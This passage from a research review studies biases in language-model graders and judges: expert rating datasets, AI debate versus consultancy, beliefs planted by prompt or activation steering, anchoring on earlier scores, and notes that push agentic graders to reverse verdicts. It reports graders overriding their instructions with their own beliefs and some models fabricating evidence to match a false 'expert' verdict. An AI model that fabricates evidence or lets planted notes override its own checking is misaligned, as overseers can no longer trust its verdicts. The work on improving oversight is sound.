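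These checks make it unlikely that the grader had merely memorised the wording of the training critiques. They cannot detect a preference for particular conclusions, because a paraphrase or translation has the same conclusion as the original. A grader that always favoured critics of utilitarianism would give both versions of an argument the same rating and pass the checks.

### Whose beliefs the ratings contain

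The human ratings used as the standard come largely from one person. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 critiques, and other experts supplied roughly a third of the ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a version with 763 critiques and compared its models with a single reference rater. If that rater's beliefs affect the ratings, a model that shares those beliefs scores better. Training on the ratings could also pass the beliefs on to a grader, much as documents about the imaginary Soriel Anvik gave a model opinions of him.

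The rubric cannot fully exclude an expert's beliefs. If the expert is unsure whether a statement is true, the correctness score depends on how likely the expert thinks it is. If a critique relies on something being intuitive, the expert combines a personal reaction with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive. Some positions depend on a disputed claim, such as that God exists, and the expert may have to take a side when a critique is simply a denial of that claim.

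Four experts rated a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is strange to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The experts disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. A model that gave the critique 0.70 would be close to three of the four experts, but it would lose marks if it were scored against Cooper's rating.

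To see how much the ratings depend on Cooper, the team had other experts rate some of the same critiques. The team measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences on each criterion, with the overall score getting half the weight for reasonably clear critiques. Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, Chi Nguyen's by 0.151 and Alexander Kastner's by 0.159. On the same three sets of critiques, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.204 to 0.211. The experts' closer agreement with Cooper suggests that LMCA measures more than Cooper's own taste.

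The team also ran a more intensive test on 52 critiques. The four experts rated all of them, and two others rated some. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their ratings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. The experts' average distances from the group's final ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's distance was 0.169. In one case, experts who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on its strength. This is the most direct evidence that people can rate an argument separately from its conclusion, but it is a single case, and the discussion may have contributed to the agreement.

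Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Three remained large after the discussion. One was about the freedom argument, and another was about a proposal to enforce ethnic mixing in housing, including by relocating households. The critique of that proposal was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its four overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The experts disagreed about whether the proposal had already taken this objection into account, and an expert's own views about personal liberty could easily influence that judgment.

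Cooper's first ratings on the test set differed from the group's final average by 0.123. After she rechecked most of them, but before the discussion, the difference was 0.077. A second reading is more likely to correct an oversight than a firm belief, so oversights probably caused much of the original difference. Cooper could also see the best model graders' ratings while she rechecked, though the team thought these ratings added little. Elsewhere in the dataset, she reviewed her largest disagreements with model graders, which may have moved the human standard slightly towards the models.

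The cross-rating can only detect beliefs that the experts do not share. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and some of the critiques are about AI safety. If they all found an argument about AI risk more convincing than other people would, their ratings would agree, which would raise the estimated ceiling. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. A stronger test would be to recruit committed utilitarians and committed opponents, and check whether their ratings of the same critiques divide along those lines.

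## Judging a debate from a mistaken starting belief

A grader with a false belief might do better if it read the best case for each side before deciding. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker language model, then decides which answer is right. Debate is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

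Debate relies on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* gives this some support, finding that on moral and other subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. But this helps the true side only if the debaters already believe it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They assign the expert's answer, which is wrong about half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates a model's answer and no opponent points out its faults.

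### Why the starting belief matters

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have known it all along. Suppose a share $A$ of the judges are right beforehand. The debate corrects a share $c$ of those who were wrong and misleads a share $m$ of those who were right. Accuracy afterwards is

$$A' = A(1-m) + (1-A)\,c$$

If $c$ is 35% and $m$ is 10%, judges who start at 40% accuracy end at 57%, and judges who start at 90% end at 84.5%. The same debate looks like a success with the first group and a failure with the second. Researchers can separate $c$ from $m$ only if they know what each judge believed before the debate.

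In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded beliefs at two levels, general and specific. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that the public may not know well, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten subtopics for each. Each topic has a true and a false general belief, and each subtopic has a matching pair of specific statements, one true and one false.

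For supersonic aircraft, the false general belief is that nobody has built a plane that can reliably fly at the speed of sound. On one subtopic, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. Someone who believes no such plane exists will probably pick the false statement.

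Human judges gave their general belief, picked a specific statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and picked again. Each debater had to argue from the general belief behind its statement, so the debater on the false side had to claim that supersonic planes did not work.

No domain experts checked the statements, and some are debatable. One topic treats as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A participant who does not count printed tissue as an organ would be classed as mistaken.

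### What debate did for people

Among the 92 people who read a debate and were asked about the same subtopic again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect, was 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The final 57.6% is 53 right answers out of 92, compared with 46 expected from guessing. The participants were clearly not guessing, because only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong answer, and guessing would have made about half of them switch. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer.

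A false general belief did not seem to make people harder to correct. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the false belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the true one. The first group gained more because more of them were wrong at the start. The debate corrected 13 of the 36 wrong answers in the first group (36%) and 6 of the 18 in the second (33%). Both groups were small, and neither gain is statistically significant by itself.

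Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to other subtopics, because this figure is so close to 57.6%. However, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the benefit might carry over fully or hardly at all.

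Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate.

### People with strong views about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, whom they defined as people who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

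The participants judged factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had sources to cite for either side. The table shows the participants' accuracy before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
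| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, which are debate's leads over consultancy in final accuracy. From before to after the debate, accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. Debate's lead was large among mainstream judges mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant.

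Both studies therefore suggest that debate helps people about equally whichever general belief they start from. Rahman and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about mistaken beliefs, though, because their two groups started only about 2 points apart on the claims themselves, compared with 42 points in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Whether someone distrusts vaccines is evidently a poor predictor of whether they will be right about cloth masks.

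Debate also improved the match between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Both sets of judgments started slightly above 0.25, the score a judge would get by always reporting 50% confidence, and only debate brought the score below it.

Judges often followed the consultant even when it was wrong. When the consultant argued against a judge's wrong answer, 75% of judges switched to the right one, but 51% gave up a right answer when the consultant argued against it.

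Part of debate's lead over consultancy could come from how the debate judges were chosen and the practice they had already had. All 68 participants did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added climate claims and put the lead at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

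### Model judges with their own beliefs

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight language models, first without assigning them any belief. Each model judged nearly all the subtopics twice, with the two sides' arguments in opposite orders.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
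| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. For both these models, the test treated the two readings of each debate as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

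The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments, with weaker models, which do not. Much of that contrast comes from where the judges started. Claude switched to a wrong answer on 17 of the 162 it first had right, or 10%, about the same as the 11% for people, but it had far more right answers to lose. If people had started at Claude's 85.3% and changed their minds at the rates they did in the experiment, they would also have got worse, falling to 81.5% after the debate by the formula above. People who knew that much about the topics would probably be harder to mislead, though.

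GPT-5.2 was a better judge by both measures. It corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and switched away from only 2 of its 168 right ones.

The three small models favoured whichever argument came first, so their losses are poor evidence about prior beliefs. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side went first and 42.4% when the false side did. Claude showed no such preference when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

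### Beliefs assigned in a prompt

The larger models already had the right answer to most questions, which left few mistaken beliefs to study. Carro and colleagues therefore used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell the model that it was a judge with a certain prior belief and should "respond authentically from this perspective". Half of the runs used the true general belief and half the false one.

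| Judge | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

The debates moved GPT-5.2 a long way towards whichever belief it had been assigned, although its overall accuracy barely changed, going from 51.5% to 52.5%. Claude shifted in the same way, but by less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whichever belief they started with.

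This could be a model's version of biased assimilation, in which a judge uses a balanced debate to strengthen the view it already has. But the prompt also changed. Before the debate, it asked which statement was correct. Afterwards, it told the judge to use only its prior belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge. That instruction alone could make a judge with a false belief less accurate. Giving judges the second prompt with an irrelevant debate would show how much of the shift the instruction causes.

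Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Claude's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its starting belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false, because it often deferred to the consultant.

The researchers compared several ways of inducing a belief in the three small models. One was to add a demographic persona to the prompt. Another, persona capping, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers had the model answer questions as a certain kind of person, such as a research scientist or a sceptic with a fear of flying. They then found the direction $v$ in which its activations differed from those of the ordinary assistant. At eight layers of the model, they adjusted the activations $h$ by

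$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activations point in the persona's direction. If this value is below the threshold $\tau$, the formula raises it to $\tau$. Otherwise, the formula changes nothing. The table shows how often the models' answers before the debate matched the intended belief.

| Method | Answers matching the belief |
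|---|---|
| Persona capping alone | 58.0% |
| Belief in prompt and persona capping | 75.6% |
| Belief in prompt | 76.3% |
| Belief and demographic persona in prompt | 77.9% |
| All three | 79.0% |

Stating the belief in the prompt caused nearly all of the effect, and the four methods that included it did not differ significantly. With capping alone, Llama's answers matched the false belief 34.3% of the time, but it already got 25.6% of the questions wrong without any intervention. This small effect is not very surprising, since the capped direction represents a type of person and not a belief about aircraft or black holes. Capping also made Gemma less accurate when the intended belief was true, so it seems to have damaged some of its knowledge.

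### Panels that deliberate

A panel might correct a member's mistaken belief if the others can explain what is wrong with it. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven model judges and split the assigned beliefs two to one or four to three. After reading the debate, the judges exchanged arguments and then gave final verdicts. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others drew judges from five models, and each judge had a demographic persona.

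The judges tended to go along with the majority. In three-judge Claude panels, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

The next table shows how often minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer and how often those with a false belief adopted it.

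| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Based on the Claude panels, Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect positions may be more persuasive than correct ones. The evidence is weak, because the difference in the three-judge panels has a p-value of 0.14 before correction for multiple tests and 0.55 after. The difference between Claude panels and mixed panels is better supported, but it is significant only with seven judges.

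Mixed panels may have done better because different models notice different flaws in an argument. Another possible explanation is that their judges held the assigned false beliefs less firmly, which would have made them easier to persuade. Before the debate, judges in the mixed seven-member panels were already right 61.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% in the Claude panels.

Requiring three-judge Claude panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could explain most of the drop.

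Group discussion did not improve people's accuracy either. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Assigned and trained beliefs

The experiments with assigned beliefs help us understand real graders only if a belief given in a prompt behaves like one acquired in training. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, because their prompts told judges both to respond from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction.

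The models made some mistakes even without an assigned belief, presumably because of their training. The table gives a rough comparison between how many of these mistakes the debates corrected and how many they corrected when models had been assigned a false belief.

| Judge | Own mistakes corrected | Mistakes corrected under a false assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 6 of 165 (4%) |
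| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 42 of 163 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 40 of 191 (21%) |

In every case, debate corrected a larger share of the models' own mistakes than of those they made under a false assigned belief. The combined rates were 37% and 13%, respectively. The rate for people was 35%, so on this measure the models' own mistakes look more like human ones than the assigned mistakes do.

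The comparison is limited because the two sets of mistakes concern different questions. Many of the models' own mistakes may have been near-guesses, which are easy to change. A false belief that training has reinforced thousands of times could be much harder to change.

Assigning a model a belief also does not erase what it knows. In the panel experiments, judges reported about 10 points more confidence in answers that matched their assigned belief, and 3.5 points more in answers that were correct. The correct answer still had some influence on judges instructed to believe otherwise. A model that had learned the false belief in training might not know the correct answer.

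Giving the judge a persona in the prompt also affects its accuracy. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the backgrounds and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges. The improvement is surprising because half of the participants whose views the model adopted were sceptics.

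The personas may have contained hints about the correct verdicts. The researchers had matched claims to the survey questions that each participant answered, and the persona prompt included a list of such answers. For example, one question was whether people without symptoms can transmit the virus, and one claim was that they may carry as much of it as people with symptoms. A mainstream participant's "yes" to the question suggests the correct verdict on the claim. If this is the explanation, the advantage should be larger for mainstream personas than for sceptical ones.

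A direct test would use the method used to give a model opinions about the imaginary Soriel Anvik. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents stating that supersonic aircraft never worked, put the same claim in another copy's prompt, and have both judge the same debates. The two copies would need to be equally confident in the false answer before the debates. Otherwise, a difference in how often they were corrected might only reflect how strongly each held the belief.

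## Telling the grader to set its beliefs aside

When a grader's own beliefs affect its grades, a developer can add a sentence to the prompt telling it to set them aside. People usually try this first because it needs no new training. In most published tests, the instruction removed only part of the bias, and some of the tests don't show whether it made the grader worse at ordinary grading.

### Telling graders to follow the key

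Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives to their default prompt on GPT-4o:

- The key-only prompt warned that the key "may differ from your own knowledge" and told the grader to mark by the key alone.
- The worked-examples prompt showed the grader sample questions with false keys and the right verdict for each.
- The step-by-step prompt asked for up to five points of reasoning before the verdict.
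- The majority-vote prompt repeated the step-by-step grading and took the most common verdict.

The table shows the gap between accuracy under the original keys and accuracy under the swapped keys (RPAG), in percentage points.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
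| Key only | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
| Step by step | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 8.1 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

The key-only instruction reduced the gap on all four question sets, for example from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open with random swaps. But it made little difference with plausible swaps, which produce the keys that most resemble real mistakes. There the gap fell by less than two points on every set.

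Step-by-step reasoning had nearly the opposite effect. It narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on every set, including from 10.9 points to 2.3 on PopQA. For random swaps, it widened the gap on three of the four sets, all except PopQA, so the paper's summary that reasoning makes results worse for random swaps is a little too general.

When GPT-4o graded the answer "Bing Russell" to a question about Mowgli's main enemy, it wrote in its reasoning that the answer repeated the key's mistake. The task required only checking whether the answer matched the key, and GPT-4o had correctly found that it did. It still rejected the answer because of its own belief that the enemy was Shere Khan.

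The researchers did not test the step-by-step prompt together with the key-only warning. A grader told both to reason and to leave the key unquestioned might compare the answer with the key and stop there. The worked examples are less encouraging, since they barely helped with random swaps and made grading worse on plausible ones. They did this even though they demonstrated the behaviour the researchers wanted, with a question where the key was Joyce John II and the answer "Joyce John II" was marked correct.

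Changing the model helped far more than changing the prompt. On NQ-Open with random swaps, GPT-5's gap was 2.8 points under the default prompt, while GPT-4o's was 22.5 points under the best alternative prompt.

### Telling graders to ignore agreement or style

In the persuasiveness tests by Zahraei and colleagues, none of the four prompts removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation, including the one that told graders to judge only the rhetoric. Explicit instructions to judge independently made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

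That last figure isn't strong evidence that the instructions backfire. If an instruction did nothing and the scores varied a little from prompt to prompt, the bias would get worse in about half the conditions. A figure somewhat below half fits an instruction with a weak and inconsistent effect. After Tulu-3's final stage of training, its gap on misinformation ranged from 2.97 to 3.42 points across the four prompts, so the wording also had little effect there compared with the size of the bias.

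Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions in the essay, debate and fact-checking tests. The same caution applies here, although the large increase in OLMo's debate gap is hard to explain by chance.

Graders also struggle to ignore features unrelated to belief. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) took 60 correct answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They instructed two graders, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, not to penalise any of this. The table shows how many points out of 10 the essays lost.

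| Rewriting | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the deductions were mostly close to zero. A grader can check whether $x = 4$ however casually the student writes it, but can't check an essay that way. Essays are also harder to rewrite in slang without weakening the argument, so some of the marks lost on essays may reflect a real loss of content.

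Jadhav and colleagues call this a failure of prompt-based debiasing. A large bias remained in their experiment, but every prompt contained the instruction, so we can't tell whether the instruction reduced it. Without it, the essays might have lost three points, or the same 1.90.

Under the rubric for LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical arguments, graders rate a critique by how far it should move a reader who starts out convinced of the position, which is a kind of instruction to set their own beliefs aside. Cooper and colleagues found that examples in the prompt could get models to reason much more thoroughly about the critiques and avoid some, but not all, of their errors. That helps with hasty verdicts, such as Claude Opus 4's approval of the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia. To test whether beliefs also affect the ratings, researchers could ask models for their own view of each position,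 then have them rate its critiques with and without an instruction to ignore that view.

### How a gap can shrink for the wrong reason

A smaller gap does not always mean a better grader. Suppose a grader gets 96% of its verdicts right under ordinary keys and 60% under false ones. A developer tries two instructions, A and B:

| Prompt | Accuracy, ordinary keys | Accuracy, false keys | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
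| Default | 96% | 60% | 36 |
| Instruction A | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| Instruction B | 78% | 60% | 18 |

Both instructions halve the gap, but only Instruction A makes the grader follow false keys more often. Instruction B narrows the gap by making the grader worse at everything else, perhaps because it now second-guesses answers that plainly match the key. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean better grading, since a grader that chose grades at random would have no gap.

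The cost matters because most keys are right. If a share $q$ of the items involve a conflict, and an instruction gains $y$ points of accuracy on those and loses $x$ points on the rest, it improves accuracy overall only if

$$q\,y > (1-q)\,x$$

When 5% of the items involve a conflict, the instruction has to gain 19 points on them for every point it loses elsewhere.

For the alternative prompts, Lee and colleagues report only the gap between accuracy with original keys and accuracy with swapped keys, but the key-only prompt probably did improve accuracy with swapped keys. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o was 96.5% accurate with the original NQ-Open keys and 59.3% accurate with random swaps, a gap of 37.2 points. The key-only prompt reduced the gap to 22.5 points. If accuracy with swapped keys had stayed at 59.3%, accuracy with the original keys would have had to fall to 81.8%. That is unlikely,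 because when the key is true, the grader's belief and the instruction lead to the same verdict.

On SciQ, step-by-step reasoning certainly lowered accuracy under the random swaps, from 49.8% with the default prompt to at most 33.8%. That maximum follows because accuracy under the original keys cannot exceed 100%, and accuracy under the random swaps was 66.2 points lower.

### Telling graders to ignore earlier scores

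A grader can also pick up a belief from the prompt. When developers have a model revise its work several times, the grading prompt often still contains the previous grade. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

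Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an earlier score. The researchers had drawn this score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included this score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B's grades hardly changed.

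The researchers then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one of the texts, a summary. One was step-by-step reasoning, and the other was a warning to disregard earlier scores and revision details.

| Prompt | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the drop. Under the default prompt, a summary with an earlier score of 3 got about 0.27 points more than one with an earlier score of 2, and the warning did remove this difference. But the grade still fell by nearly half a point whenever there was an earlier score. A developer who checked only whether grades followed the earlier scores would have concluded that the warning worked.

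The warning also raised the grade from 4.25 to 4.50 when the prompt contained no earlier score to disregard. An instruction about bias can evidently make a grader more generous in general. Nobody had established the correct grade for the summary, so we can't tell whether 4.50 was more accurate.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. A company supplied 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes, from compliant to prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 classified the messages again, sometimes with a prompt that included a wrong label presented as the result of an earlier evaluation.

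On the 219 messages, the wrong label cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% under the default prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.6%. This drop was smaller, 5.5 points instead of 7.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was also lower than under the default prompt both with and without the label, much as with Instruction B in the invented example. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

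These results make step-by-step reasoning look expensive, but the 219 messages are a biased sample, because they are the ones an earlier classifier found easy enough to get right. On the other 222, reasoning raised accuracy without the label from 21.6% to 36.9%. Combining the two groups gives a different picture:

| Prompt | No earlier label | Wrong label shown | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 48.8% | 39.7% | 9.1 |
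| Step by step | 52.4% | 42.4% | 10.0 |
| Warning | 51.9% | 48.3% | 3.6 |

Over all 441 messages, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 somewhat more accurate and left the bias about the same. The warning removed more than half of the bias without reducing accuracy. This is the best result for an instruction in any of these experiments. However, it comes from one model and one company's messages, and the same warning failed on the summary.

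### Telling the grader which data is false

Trying to help the grader can also make it less accurate. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026), nine models turned short lists of facts about Czechia and Slovakia into sentences. Some lists were true, some were counterfactual, with real names and dates swapped, and the rest were about invented people and places. Graders then scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it expressed the list.

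The researchers had already told the graders in the prompt to treat every listed fact as true, even if it was nonsense, and never to penalise a text for being implausible. In a further test, they added one line disclosing whether the list was factual, counterfactual or fictional, and changed nothing else in the prompt. They did not disclose which facts they had altered or what score people had given the text.

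The table shows how well two graders agreed with human scores on 540 texts, measured by weighted kappa. A model's scores vary between runs, so the researchers also reran the original prompt without the extra line.

| Grader | Original prompt | Original prompt, repeated | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.592 | 0.568 | 0.499 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.709 |

With disclosure, DeepSeek's agreement with people fell from 0.592 to 0.499, much more than on the plain rerun. The paper elsewhere gives 0.555 for the same grader and texts, so agreement varies more between runs than the single rerun suggests, but 0.499 is below all three figures without disclosure. Disclosure changed 23.5% of DeepSeek's scores, compared with 11.1% for the rerun. Kimi K3's agreement with people hardly changed.

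DeepSeek also became more lenient. Its scores for texts based on counterfactual lists rose by 0.25 points, while those for texts based on true lists stayed about the same. On the full set of texts, DeepSeek had scored the counterfactual ones 0.18 points below the factual ones, whereas the gap in scores from Kimi, the more reliable grader, was only 0.05. A researcher who looked only at this gap might have thought the disclosure corrected a bias, even though it made the individual scores less accurate.

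Kochelka and colleagues don't explain the fall. DeepSeek may not have penalized real mistakes in the writing because it attributed them to the false data. It may also have had few contrary beliefs to set aside. When the researchers asked it to classify the texts, it labeled 45% of the counterfactual ones as factual. For those texts, the extra line described a conflict that DeepSeek had not detected.

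The instruction to disregard beliefs was present throughout, so its effect was not tested. The result shows that announcing a conflict can do harm even when the grader already has that instruction. The human scores also have limits, because the researchers assigned them themselves, with one final score per text, and none of them spoke Upper Sorbian, one of the four languages.

### The "strict grader" prompt

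Instructions can also raise or lower a grader's marks overall. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, compared model graders with pairs of human markers on two university exams. For a computer vision exam that 570 students took, the default prompt described the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". A stricter version called it "HARSH", told it to award the minimum defensible score for faulty work, and added "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

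The two human markers differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. Under the default prompt, the 17 open models differed from the human average by 2.85 to 7.49 points. Under the strict prompt, 14 of them had errors of 8 points or more, and three of those gave nearly everyone zero. The leading proprietary models were more stable. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

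When the researchers tested the parts of the prompt separately on three models, the "harsh" description alone changed the error by less than two points. The two sentences about withholding credit were what increased the error. The ban on partial credit contradicted the rubric, which awarded it. In two of the runs, the researchers read the explanations for submissions that got zero. The model had listed the parts that deserved credit in 20% of these explanations in one run and 43% in the other.

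On a machine-learning exam with 1,038 students, the same strict prompt made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had been too generous on this exam, so lowering every mark brought some of them closer to the human average. With GPT-5.4, a lenient prompt reduced the error from 4.69 to 2.69 points on the first exam, where the model had been too severe, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second.

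None of this involves beliefs about facts, but it affects how we should read the other experiments. GPT-4o's main error with false keys was to reject answers that matched them. Any instruction that made GPT-4o accept more answers could narrow its gap, even if GPT-4o relied on the key no more than before. For a grader that accepts too many answers, such as Qwen-3-4B-think, the same instruction would probably widen the gap. A prompt that works on one set of answers should therefore be tested again on another.

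### Whether the grader should disregard what it is told

So far the aim has been for the grader to ignore its belief or the information in the prompt. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded but Not Immune* that the grader should instead check such information against evidence.

The researchers studied agentic graders, which can run code, query databases and open files to check whether another AI system has completed a task. The graders first judged each task without any hint. They then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict, always the opposite of the grader's own. Across four graders and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts.

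In one case, a grader confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but still failed the work because of the note. The researchers call this over-trust and attribute 67% to 75% of the two Claude graders' harmful changes to it. The smaller open models more often stopped checking early or made up evidence for the expert's verdict.

The Claude graders also gave in more often on tasks they investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling a grader to look harder won't help. But the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23), and hard tasks may both take longer to investigate and leave a grader less sure of its verdict.

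The note sometimes helped. When the grader's first verdict was wrong, the note was right, and it led the grader to correct 30% of these errors. The researchers tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first was a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable, with an instruction to reach its own conclusion. The second made the grader cite evidence for each requirement. The third gave it grading principles drawn from its past runs, and the fourth added a second pass that overturned any failing verdict without a specific observed fault.

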